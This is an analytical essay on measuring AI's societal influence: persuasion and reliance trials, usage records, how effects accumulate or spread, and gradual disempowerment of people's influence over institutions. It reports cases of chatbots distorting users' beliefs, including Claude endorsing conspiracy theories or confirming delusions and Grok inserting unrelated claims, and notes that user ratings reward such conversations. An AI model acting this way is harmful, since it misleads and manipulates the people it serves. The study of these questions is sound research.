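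The encounters in the trial also need to resemble those outside it. Participants in the trial spent 18 to 20 minutes researching two subjects chosen for them, while a voter at home might type one question and read half the answer. Usage records can help because they show what people actually ask. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing, and processing documents made up 89.5% of what users typed in political conversations. Much of this was paperwork and other dealings with public institutions.

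A trial of factual knowledge covers only the first of those uses. For the paperwork, a more useful trial would test whether people who get AI help with a task such as a benefits appeal are more likely to win it. If they are, AI might give some people more influence over an institution, at least until the institution adjusts to many more appeals. Researchers who started with a concern about misinformation probably wouldn't have thought to run that trial.

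### What a lasting link would need

Studying slow change would require repeating both the surveys and the analysis of usage records, with the same survey questions every year. Otherwise, a change of wording could easily look like a trend, as the gap between 9% and 13% shows. The surveys would also need larger samples. If daily emotional use rose from 4% to 5% of adults, surveys would need about 6,700 people each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, more than three times as many as AISI's survey had.

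Surveys depend on memory, so researchers would also want records from the companies that run chatbots. Several companies already publish some, including Anthropic's count of election conversations, but their figures are hard to combine. Stein compares the share of activity that relates to computing and mathematical work in several sets of records:

| Records | Period | What they measure | Share |
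|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot | 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Claude app | November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | 2024–2025 | Usage | 36.6% |
| Claude, through developers' own software | November 2025 | Usage | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models | 2025 | Amount of text | 58.0% |
| Public agent tools | 2024–2026 | Downloads | 92.0% |

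These products have different users, and the records come from different years, use different units and classify activities differently. Microsoft's method spreads common activities across many occupations, which lowers the share for any one of them. A reader who saw only one of these rows could badly misjudge what people use AI for.

Counts of people would be more useful than counts of conversations, because some users raise a subject far more often than others, as they did in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. Companies could report how many users had at least one political or emotional conversation in a month, and how many had at least 20. Researchers would still need a survey to find out how many people use several chatbots, because a company cannot see what its users do on a competitor's.

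The trials would need repeating as well. Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, points out that randomized trials of AI are hard to run because the technology changes quickly and more and more people already use it. The political-knowledge trial has both problems. Its chatbots are several generations old, and most search engines have since added AI summaries, so a group told to use a search engine today would be using AI too.

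If a repeated trial gave a different result, the cause could be a change in the models or in the people. Including the same old model in every round would help researchers separate the two. Anyone would have to be able to download that model, so that no company could alter or withdraw it. If it became less persuasive over the years, people would presumably have become warier or already heard its arguments.

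No single trial will settle much, so someone would also have to pool the results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) does this for experiments in which people work with generative AI on a task. Its search found 1,759 records, and an AI agent extracts from each one how well people did alone, how well they did with AI and, where reported, how well the AI did alone. The analysis updates itself as new experiments appear. Pooling is fairly easy here because most of these experiments report some performance score. Trials of persuasion and dependence use a wider range of outcomes, and pooling them would work much better if researchers first agreed on a few common questions.

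### Whether AISI should build it

The case for having a body like AISI run trials and track AI usage rests on the claim that governments need to know how AI is changing society before the changes become hard to reverse. They cannot learn this from trials or usage figures alone, so somebody has to do both together for years. AISI seems a good candidate because it is skilled at running trials, has access to models and has the standing of a public body.

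AISI's skill is the easiest part of the argument to accept. Its trials have included nearly 100,000 participations, and for the political-knowledge study its staff designed both a survey and a trial around one question, though the two didn't fit together perfectly.

AISI's public output makes it less clear whether the institute still gives this work priority. Its blog listed no posts under "Human Influence" between 8 June and 26 October 2026, and most of its posts in that time concerned cybersecurity, biology or the behaviour of AI agents. The June post introduced a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, and an April post dealt with how the wording of a question affects flattery, so both concerned tests of models. But the blog is a poor guide to the institute's priorities, because trials take months to run and longer to publish. The petition experiments, whose lead author Hackenburg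 was also on AISI's political-knowledge team, were published in a journal that October.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes receives models before their public release, so it could have trial results ready when millions of people start using them. But access to a model doesn't include records of how people use it, which the project lacks most. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary. If sharing usage records were also voluntary, a company could refuse, or could stop once the figures became embarrassing, which is when they would matter most.

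Being a government body might help AISI persuade companies to cooperate, but many people would object to such a body examining citizens' conversations about politics or their private troubles. AISI could avoid reading any conversations by agreeing on definitions with the companies and receiving only totals, which outside auditors would check. The project would also measure how much influence people have over their government. Because the government has an interest in the result, AISI would need a guarantee that it could publish whatever it found.

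Stein's tool count already tracks adoption, and AISI has a team whose task is to study adoption. This weakens the possible objection that the work lies outside AISI's scope because the institute has said it concentrates on impacts closely tied to what models can do.

Cost is a better objection, although payments to participants would be a small part of it. At £12 an hour, the rate in the petition experiments, a ten-minute survey of 6,700 people would cost about £13,400 before the panel's fees. But counting AI users requires a random sample of households, which costs far more than a paid panel because interviewers have to follow up people who don't reply. A yearly series also needs staff and funding that outlast changes of government.

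Statistical offices already run surveys of that kind. Britain's Office for National Statistics has the samples, the legal safeguards for personal data and decades of practice at keeping questions constant. It would run the surveys better than AISI could, but it doesn't run persuasion trials or test unreleased models.

The objections are therefore stronger against AISI doing everything itself than against the project. AISI could run the trials and pay to add a few questions to an existing national survey. Sharing work in this way has precedents. Stein's tool count is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, and AISI ran a pilot study of workplace productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit. But neither partner could supply the companies' usage records. Without a lasting agreement or a law requiring companies to report them, the project would have good estimates of how conversations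 affect people but would have to rely on people's recollections of how many conversations they have.

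## From effects on individuals to a change across society

Suppose the companies did share their usage records, so that researchers knew both how far a conversation with AI moves people and how many people have one. It would be tempting to multiply the two and call the result a change in society. That calculation relies on six premises:

1. A conversation with an AI system shifts a person's opinions or habits by some amount.
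2. Many people have such conversations.
3. The shifts point the same way, so they add up across people.
4. The shifts last, so they add up over time.
5. What happens to one person doesn't change the outcome for anyone else.
6. People will go on responding to AI as they do in today's trials.

Trials support the claim that conversations with AI change people, and usage records could show how many people have these conversations. The other premises are much less certain. If they are false, the change across society could be smaller or larger than the sum of the individual effects.

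### Which way people move

Velez and colleagues tested a slanted chatbot for eight weeks. It contradicted each person's view, moving opponents of a basic income 0.057 standard deviations toward the policy and supporters 0.022 away from it.

In a population split evenly between supporters and opponents, average support would rise by (0.057 − 0.022) / 2, or about 0.018. The average person would move by (0.057 + 0.022) / 2, or about 0.040, so more than half of the individual movement would cancel out. In the experiment, most people started out in favour, and the chatbot argued against the policy with 903 people and for it with 519. Weighting the two effects by those numbers gives a net rise of about 0.007, a fifth of the reported average effect of 0.034. These figures are rough because the researchers compared supporters and opponents only after seeing the data and neither estimate is precise.

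The single open conversation had the opposite pattern, moving supporters 0.42 toward opposition and opponents 0.22 toward support. If the two groups were equal in size, average support would fall by 0.10. A chatbot that contradicted everyone would therefore raise average support for a basic income if it did so in passing, but lower it if it did so openly.

Opinions can also change while the average stays the same. When a chatbot contradicts everyone, the two sides move closer together, and a chatbot that flattered everyone might drive them apart. A poll of average support could miss either change.

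The experiment's chatbot argued for a basic income only to people who didn't already support it, so the results don't show what would happen if a chatbot argued for it to everyone. If supporters' views didn't change, average support in an evenly split population would rise by half of 0.057, or about 0.029.

### Slants that many users share

Chatbots can also shift opinion without anyone intending it. An answer about rent control might lean slightly one way because of the text a model learned from. Across millions of users, these slants would nearly cancel out if they differed at random from one conversation to the next, but not if every user got the same slant.

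The formula for the variance of an average covers both cases. Suppose each of n users shifts by an amount that is zero on average and has standard deviation σ, and the shifts of any two users have correlation ρ. The variance of the average shift is then:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the n shifts, which includes σ² once for each user and ρσ² once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of users. Averaging divides this variance by n². As n grows, the individual part shrinks toward zero, but the number of pairs grows about as fast as n², so the shared part remains.

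Suppose there are a million users and their slants have a standard deviation σ of 5 points on a 100-point scale. If the slants were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.005 points. If the correlation between any two users' slants were 0.1, the standard deviation of the average would be about 1.6 points, and adding another million users would hardly reduce it.

The correlation depends partly on how users are divided among models. If the slant comes entirely from the model and everyone uses the same one, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation stays at 5 points. With four equally popular models whose slants are unrelated, two users chosen at random have a 25% chance of using the same model, so ρ is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 2.5 points. If one of the four has 70% of users and the others have 10% each, the standard deviation is 3.6 points.

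Competition between models helps less if they lean the same way. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites several studies that found a left-wing slant in what language models write about American politics. But in AISI's trial of political knowledge, people who used a search engine moved toward progressive views about as much as people who used a chatbot. If chatbots merely replace search, that shift isn't a new change in society.

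Persuasion trials can't measure the correlation, because the researchers choose which side each chatbot takes. Asking many chatbots the same questions without telling them which side to take would be more informative.

### Adding up over time

A simple equation describes how repeated pushes accumulate:

x(t+1) = d·x(t) + e

Here x(t) is how far a person has shifted after t weeks, d is the share of the shift that survives each week, and e is the shift added each week. If d is 1, nothing fades, and the shift after t weeks is t × e. If d is less than 1, the shift levels off at e / (1 − d), where the amount lost each week equals the amount added.

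For example, if d is 0.85 and e is 0.0070 standard deviations, the shift is 0.0070 after one week. After two weeks it is 0.85 × 0.0070 + 0.0070, or 0.0130, and after three it is 0.0180. It reaches 0.034 after eight weeks, the same as the effect in the eight-week experiment, and never exceeds 0.047.

Pushes can also have less effect because a person has already heard the arguments, which is called saturation. If nobody could move by more than 0.1 standard deviations, the effect of each new push might be proportional to the distance left to that limit. The equation then has the same form as for decay, with d equal to 1 − e/0.1. But after the persuader stops, a saturated shift doesn't fade as it would under decay.

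All the rows in this table match the eight-week result, assuming an equal push every week:

| How pushes accumulate | 8 weeks | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.034 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Saturation at 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.093 | 0.10 |
| Decay of 15% a week | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Decay of 15% a week, except for a permanent tenth of each push | 0.034 | 0.074 | 0.38 |

After ten years, the largest figure is nearly fifty times the smallest. Even a perfect measurement of the effect at the end of an eight-week trial would not show which row is correct.

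Existing trials provide some evidence about d. When Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that praised social media, the effect faded at a rate that implies 81% to 88% of it survived each week. The one-month follow-up to the British persuasion study implies about 80%. At those rates, the total effect of a constant weekly push would level off at five to eight times the effect of a single week, so the weekly effects on this kind of opinion would not simply add up.

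But the fading may slow down. If an effect shrank by 20% every week, only about 2% of it would remain after four months. In the contest between Claude Opus 4.6 and human persuaders, 14% of the effect on attitudes still remained months later. Some of each shift may therefore be close to permanent, as in the last row of the table. Over ten years, that remainder would matter far more than the part that fades, and measuring it would take follow-ups of a year or longer.

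There is less evidence on saturation, because the comparison between people who gave the chatbot more chances to express its slant and people who gave it fewer was too imprecise to be conclusive.

Reliance could behave differently from opinion, because each use of AI might make the next more likely. If this feedback were strong enough, d would exceed 1, and reliance would accelerate until something else limited it. Trials that take AI away and test what people can do alone haven't estimated d, because most test people once, shortly after the help ends.

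### When people affect one another

Trials usually assume that a person's outcome doesn't depend on which condition other people received. Statisticians call this "no interference", and it is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. It fails in the imagined trial of 77 million people, and also when a whole society uses AI.

Suppose a persuasive conversation moves the person who has it by 4 points, and everyone also moves by up to 2 points in proportion to the share of their friends who have had one. If researchers give the conversation to a random half of a town, those people move by 5 points and the rest by 1. The measured difference is 4 points, but giving the conversation to the whole town would have moved everyone by 6. Researchers would also measure a difference of 4 points in a trial of scattered strangers, because hardly any of the participants' friends would have had the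 conversation.

Effects that spread between friends can be larger than direct ones. In 2010, researchers sent a message encouraging people to vote to 61 million Facebook users. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the message directly led about 60,000 people to vote and led another 280,000 to vote through their friends. The researchers measured the indirect effect by comparing friends of people who had received the message with friends of people who hadn't. They found it only among close friends. The estimate of 280,000 is less certain than the direct one. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), a review of methods, notes that the analysis didn't properly account for direct effects. An experiment in 2012 corrected this problem.

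Other people, including rival campaigns, can also weaken an effect. A chatbot may persuade a voter to support a new tax, only for her family to talk her out of it. A trial can show what one campaign would gain from a chatbot if its opponents did nothing, but if they used an equally persuasive chatbot on the same voters, the two effects could cancel out.

News coverage of a chatbot reaches people who never used it. When Grok began inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations, many people presumably learned of it from the press. Such coverage could spread the claims or make people more suspicious of chatbots in general. Either way, it would also affect a trial's control group.

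### What the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments left open

Research on social media has already faced these problems. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academics on experiments with Facebook and Instagram users. The results are some of the best evidence about social media and politics, but they mostly show the effects on individuals whose friends used the platforms as usual.

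In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of the users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election and paid the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. Deactivation reduced political participation, mainly online. Its effects on polarization, turnout and the perceived legitimacy of the election were all close to zero.

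In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced politically like-minded sources' share of the posts people saw on Facebook from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. Among 23,377 users, this had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

In another of these experiments, researchers removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effects on knowledge, polarization, turnout or views of the candidates.

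People who quit Facebook for six weeks still lived among people who used it, read newspapers that followed what happened there and chose between politicians who campaigned on it. Small effects on those who quit therefore don't show that Facebook had little effect on American politics. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that removing many users at once could have "general equilibrium" effects on how people get information and what the media cover.

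Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, go further and call such problems fundamental barriers to causal inference. One of their examples is an experiment that replaced participants' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that the change greatly reduced the time people spent on the platforms. But participants' friends still had the algorithmic feeds and shared posts they saw there, so the treatment group was still partly exposed to posts the algorithm had selected.

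Deactivation experiments can also miss the lasting effects of past use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare them to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. The users would forget very little, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, in an experiment on X, switching on the algorithmic feed for people who hadn't been using it affected their political views, but switching it off for existing users had no detectable effect.

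Nyhan and colleagues also say that their design can't capture cumulative effects over years. They found no evidence that the effects varied with how long people had been on Facebook. This is mildly reassuring, but even recent members had lived for years in a country where many people used Facebook.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these problems to generally bias estimates toward zero. That is plausible for social media, where each user's feed depends on other people's behaviour, but less clear for chatbots. Most chatbot conversations are private, so one user's treatment doesn't directly change what another user sees. If rival persuaders or wary users would weaken the effects outside a trial, the trial's estimate will be too high.

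### How users adapt

The persuasion trials mostly measure how people respond before they have learned to expect persuasion from a chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. All participants then talked with a model instructed to change their political views, GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and Grok 4.5 in the second.

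The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1%, with an interval of 36.8% to 59.5%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue made no clear difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which suggests that people can become more resistant to persuasion without coming to distrust chatbots in general.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the change by 2.06 points. The combined change without a warning was 8.42 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half, although the two figures weight the experiments differently. But part of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion, because the model mostly argued against people's starting views, and extreme answers tend to move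 toward the middle when people answer a second time. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

Political conflict may have a similar effect without any official warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which was told to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed toward the party they opposed. This message reduced persuasion by 23%. A stronger version, which also linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, reduced persuasion by 28% and lowered the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%.

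People who read the stronger message wrote more and argued more. They also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and less supportive of politicians who use it to gather information on policy. The chatbot was arguing for the expert consensus, so by resisting it they held on to a mistaken belief. Greater wariness would therefore reduce the benefits of AI persuasion as well as the harms.

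In both studies, people read the message just before the conversation. A warning read months earlier might have much less effect, and people might stop noticing one that appeared every day. But politicians can repeat an accusation for years and reach people outside any trial. DiGiuseppe and Robison point to Donald Trump's attacks on "woke" AI and a left-wing campaign to boycott ChatGPT. Even without a message, Republicans in their study were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

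Growing wariness reduces e in the accumulation equation. If wariness halved every weekly push, the shift would settle at half the level. Familiarity could instead increase e, since participants in the eight-week experiment came to trust their chatbot slightly more during the first month. If each party's supporters used only chatbots they considered friendly, the chatbots' slants could cancel out nationally while reinforcing each group's views.

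### Randomizing towns and staggering releases

Researchers could compare towns with and without a new AI feature, such as memory of past conversations, to measure effects that spread between people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite experiments that randomized whole Reddit communities and municipalities.

Companies already know how to test whether a product's effects spread between people. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a two-week test at Facebook of a new way to reply to friends' stories, which are short-lived posts. The company randomized some users individually and others in clusters of connected people. If the effect is larger in the clusters, that is evidence that it spreads between users. A similar test of a chatbot could show whether its influence spreads through offices or families.

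Comparing towns is less precise than comparing individuals because differences shared by people in the same town don't average out as more of them are surveyed. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in each of 100 towns, half of the towns have the feature, and the opinions of people in the same town have a correlation of 0.01. The margin of error on the difference is then about 0.041 standard deviations. Surveying 10,000 people in each town would reduce it only to 0.039. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 300 towns, or somewhat fewer if they also measured opinions beforehand.

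Staggered releases are easier to ask of a company, because everyone eventually gets the product. Facebook opened to one college campus after another, and economists later used the timing to estimate its effect on students' mental health. If Facebook had chosen the order at random, the economists wouldn't have had to worry that the first campuses differed from the rest. An AI company could release a feature to regions in random order and publish the dates. The comparison would end once the last region received the feature, so if that happened six months after the first release, it couldn't reveal an effect that takes five years to appear.

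Outside researchers would need the companies' cooperation for most of this. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a survey of experiments on social media, notes that platforms routinely run these experiments but seldom open them to academics.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend studying changes that take longer than any experiment by combining trials with models of how people interact, then checking the models' predictions against what happens. Their example is community notes, short corrections that users attach to misleading posts. Trials found that the notes had a large effect on people who saw them. But a model fitted to data from the 2020 election predicted little change in how many people saw misinformation, because posts from influential accounts spread widely before anyone labels them and many never get a label. Later observations confirmed that the notes arrived too late to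 reduce engagement much.

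## Human influence over institutions

The estimates so far cover what people believe, how they act and how much they rely on AI. The actions of a government or company then depend on how it responds to people, and AI can change that response too.

AISI uses "human influence" to mean AI's influence on humans, which Gausen defines as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't. In discussions of gradual disempowerment, the term means people's influence on the economy, culture and state they live under.

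People's influence on institutions is harder to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful starting point by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control always belongs to somebody and concerns some level of decision. A town's residents may have no say in which software the council buys but still decide, through elections, whether it builds a bypass. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a faulty system deletes half the letters that residents send to the council, the residents lose some control without anyone else gaining it.

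AI can influence an institution by influencing the people who act on it. A chatbot that persuades voters to elect a candidate, for example, also influences the government. The UK AI Security Institute warns about this route when it says that AI could manipulate large groups of people and cause social instability. But AI can also change how a government treats voters without talking to any of them.

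### Why institutions might stop needing people

The main theory of how this could happen comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, markets and cultures broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without human labour and thought.
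3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose some of their power over institutions.
4. Some institutions already profit from things that harm people, and AI will help them do this more effectively.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the law.
6. If this continues, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

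A government funded by income tax needs people who are healthy, educated and willing to work. It also needs soldiers and clerks to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. It could also use AI to shape culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise against it. In this theory, the public could lose influence without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that seeks power. Making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent that, because the designers may work for the institutions that no longer need the public.

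Evidence is most needed for the claim that institutions respond to people largely because they depend on their labour. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work but politicians in many democracies court them for their votes. This suggests that votes can be enough to keep institutions responsive, at least while working people still count the ballots, staff the courts and serve in the police. Nobody has seen a state that needed almost no people to do these jobs.

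### Who would lose power, and would they let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the theory, objects that people can have economic power without wages. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it and give it to people. But few people own much capital, so the notes predict that power will become concentrated among a small number of humans. According to the notes, it is hard to see how this group would lose power too, because the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to be pushed aside, and would have a strong incentive to act on the answer.

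The notes estimate that a scenario in which all humans lose power even though engineers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a guess after a couple of days' reading, but the reasoning about leaders is plausible. It does little to reassure everyone else, because a resident whose council has stopped listening is in much the same position whether the council answers to a few hundred shareholders or to nobody.

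The notes also argue that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological version of this objection. He argues that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse and none that slows it down. They also treat people as passive, when real populations interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, for example, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock of lost jobs, while China's government could control how fast AI spreads. He concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

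This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that just extends current trends. But the examples also show that resistance depends heavily on bargaining power, which AI may take away. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts and had no good substitute for the writers. A strike by people whose work AI already does would cost their employer nothing. The machine-breakers had less success, and Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts is often short-lived. Societies may therefore be best able to respond early, when there is the least evidence that anything is wrong. That weakens the case for waiting until the problem is obvious and makes early measurement more valuable.

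### A town where chatbots persuade nobody

Persuasion trials might not provide such early evidence. In a town where no chatbot had ever changed anyone's opinion, every trial would find an effect of zero, whether or not residents were losing influence over their institutions.

The town's planning officers read the letters that residents send about proposed buildings, and they change about 20 of every 100 decisions that draw objections. The council then cuts the planning budget and buys an AI system that summarises the letters and drafts the decisions. The one remaining officer signs 60 drafts a day. The system dismisses most letters as irrelevant, and objections now change only 4 decisions in 100.

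Something similar happens when the town's largest employer automates its call centre. Managers no longer have staff to warn them when customers hate a new charge, and they no longer worry that staff will leave if they have to defend it.

Residents hold the same opinions as before, write the same letters and vote for the same councillors, but they have less influence. A persuasion trial, however large, would not detect this change, though a reliance trial might detect part of it if the officer signs the drafts because she has come to trust them. If the council also removes her, researchers would have no one left in the planning office whose reliance they could study.

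However, handing decisions to AI doesn't have to reduce people's influence. Overworked officers may only skim the letters, and a system that read every one carefully might change 30 decisions in 100 instead of 20. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that well-aligned AI could give people more effective control than flawed human officials do. A count of automated decisions would be the same in both versions of the town, so it can't show whether people have lost influence.

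### A town where chatbots persuade almost everyone

In another town, highly persuasive chatbots raise support from 40% to 55% for charging drivers to enter the centre. Candidates who favour the charge win the next election and introduce it. After a year, drivers find it costs them more than they expected. Support falls to 42%, and a new council abolishes the charge.

A persuasion trial in this town would correctly find a large effect. But the council followed the residents' views in both directions, so they kept their influence over it. Shoppers could likewise keep their influence over a company when chatbots persuade them to buy its new brand of shoes. If the shoes fall apart, people stop buying them and the company has to improve them or close.

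The residents kept their influence because they could judge the charge by living with it. If the company behind the chatbots could push support back up to 55% whenever it fell, the council would still be following public opinion, but the company would control that opinion. A study that measured only how the council responded to public opinion would miss the company's influence. Such control is more likely on subjects that voters can't check against their own experience, such as a trade agreement whose effects take a decade to appear.

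People can therefore lose influence over their institutions without a large effect in a persuasion trial, as in the planning town, where they weren't persuaded of anything. A large effect also doesn't mean that people have lost influence, since those in the town with the road charge were persuaded and kept theirs.

### Where trials still help

Trials are most informative about routes of influence that depend on what people think and decide, such as voting. For these routes, a null result would be reassuring if the conditions favoured an effect.

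The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues concern how citizens put pressure on officials between elections. They show that a chatbot can get more people to sign, but they could not measure how much attention officials give to the signatures. More signatures may not mean more influence, because officials who know that signatures have become easy to collect may give each one less weight. If a council receives three times as many signatures but gives each one a quarter as much attention, the public's total influence falls by a quarter.

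The two kinds of influence are hardest to separate in culture, because a culture consists largely of what people believe, enjoy and expect of one another. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans will continue to steer culture as its consumers, even if AI produces most of it, because people who choose content that harms them will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are doing well. In the trials of companionship, however, people who had used a warm chatbot for a month wanted AI companionship more than people who had used a cold one, although the warmth had no clear benefit for their well-being. So AI can change what people demand as well as what they are offered. The changes were small, though, and the trials were too short to show whether people would notice the lack of benefit and turn away.

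Trials can also reveal a habit of deferring to AI, which matters when officials have it. The existing advice trials are an imperfect guide to how officials behave, because participants were making decisions about their own lives. A benefits officer might defer more than they did, because she won't go hungry if she accepts a bad recommendation, or less, because she has training and a manager or court may later examine her decision. Only a trial with officials could show which difference matters more.

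### Disempowerment in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for disempowerment in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked with Kulveit on the theory of gradual disempowerment.

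Sharma and colleagues study what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature when she doesn't really believe that. Or, short of time, she might ask the AI to write her public comment, which then fails to express her view.

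Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment "potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They counted potential as severe when, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion or the user handed over decisions in many areas of life. They recorded "actualized" disempowerment only when the transcript contained a sign of it, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

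One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, and another rated the rest. The main results were:

| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Signs of actually distorted value judgments | None found | – |

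Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. In some of the worst cases, users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most of these users expressed no regret. In other cases, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and soon felt that it hadn't been them speaking.

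Rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Part of the rise came from a shift towards personal topics, but the share also rose within those topics. Newer models may have contributed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer users would have complained about failed tasks, so personal conversations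 would have made up a larger share of those rated. The researchers don't attribute the trend to any one cause.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs up than average. They gave lower ratings when the transcript showed that they had acted against their values, but above-average ratings when it showed that their beliefs had actually been distorted. A developer that trained its models on such ratings alone could therefore make the problem worse. In a separate test, Anthropic's standard method of scoring replies for training did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

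### What a transcript can't show

Gausen lists monitoring chat logs among the ways to measure AI's influence, and says it can track real-world behaviour. In the Anthropic study, however, if someone follows Claude's advice and regrets it, their regret appears in the data only if they return to the same conversation and say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures for actual disempowerment as a likely lower bound.

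The figures could also be too high, because when an event is very rare, false alarms can make up a large share of what even an accurate classifier flags. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the conversations it rated as having severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

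The rates don't show how many people are affected either, because the same vulnerable users probably account for many of the cases. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these users would have been better off without Claude, given that friends also endorse unfounded suspicions and help write regrettable messages.

The study measures situational disempowerment, and even a perfect version of it would not measure people's influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues describe the process in Kulveit's theory as "more permanent, structural, and pervasive", and say it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. By their definition, someone who understands the plans for the forest, knows what she values and writes her own comment is fully empowered, even if the planning authority never reads it.

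These studies suggest one way that individuals' reliance on AI could weaken human influence over institutions. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams are more productive but their work reflects the people's values less faithfully, competition will favour the less faithful work. For example, a newspaper whose reporters let AI choose their angles might publish twice as many stories as its rival and drive it out of business. Trials could test the effect on individuals by checking whether people who write with AI still endorse the result a week later. Finding out whether the market rewards less faithful work would require studying institutions.

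### Recording how an institution responds

A study of people's influence over an institution has to record what the institution does when people want something different. For a planning office, that means recording how much its decisions still change when residents object.

Simply counting changed decisions, as in the imagined town, could mislead. The number might fall because developers had started submitting better plans, or because residents were using chatbots to send more letters with weaker arguments. Comparing applications that drew objections with those that drew none wouldn't solve the problem, since bad plans attract more objections and would often be rejected even without them.

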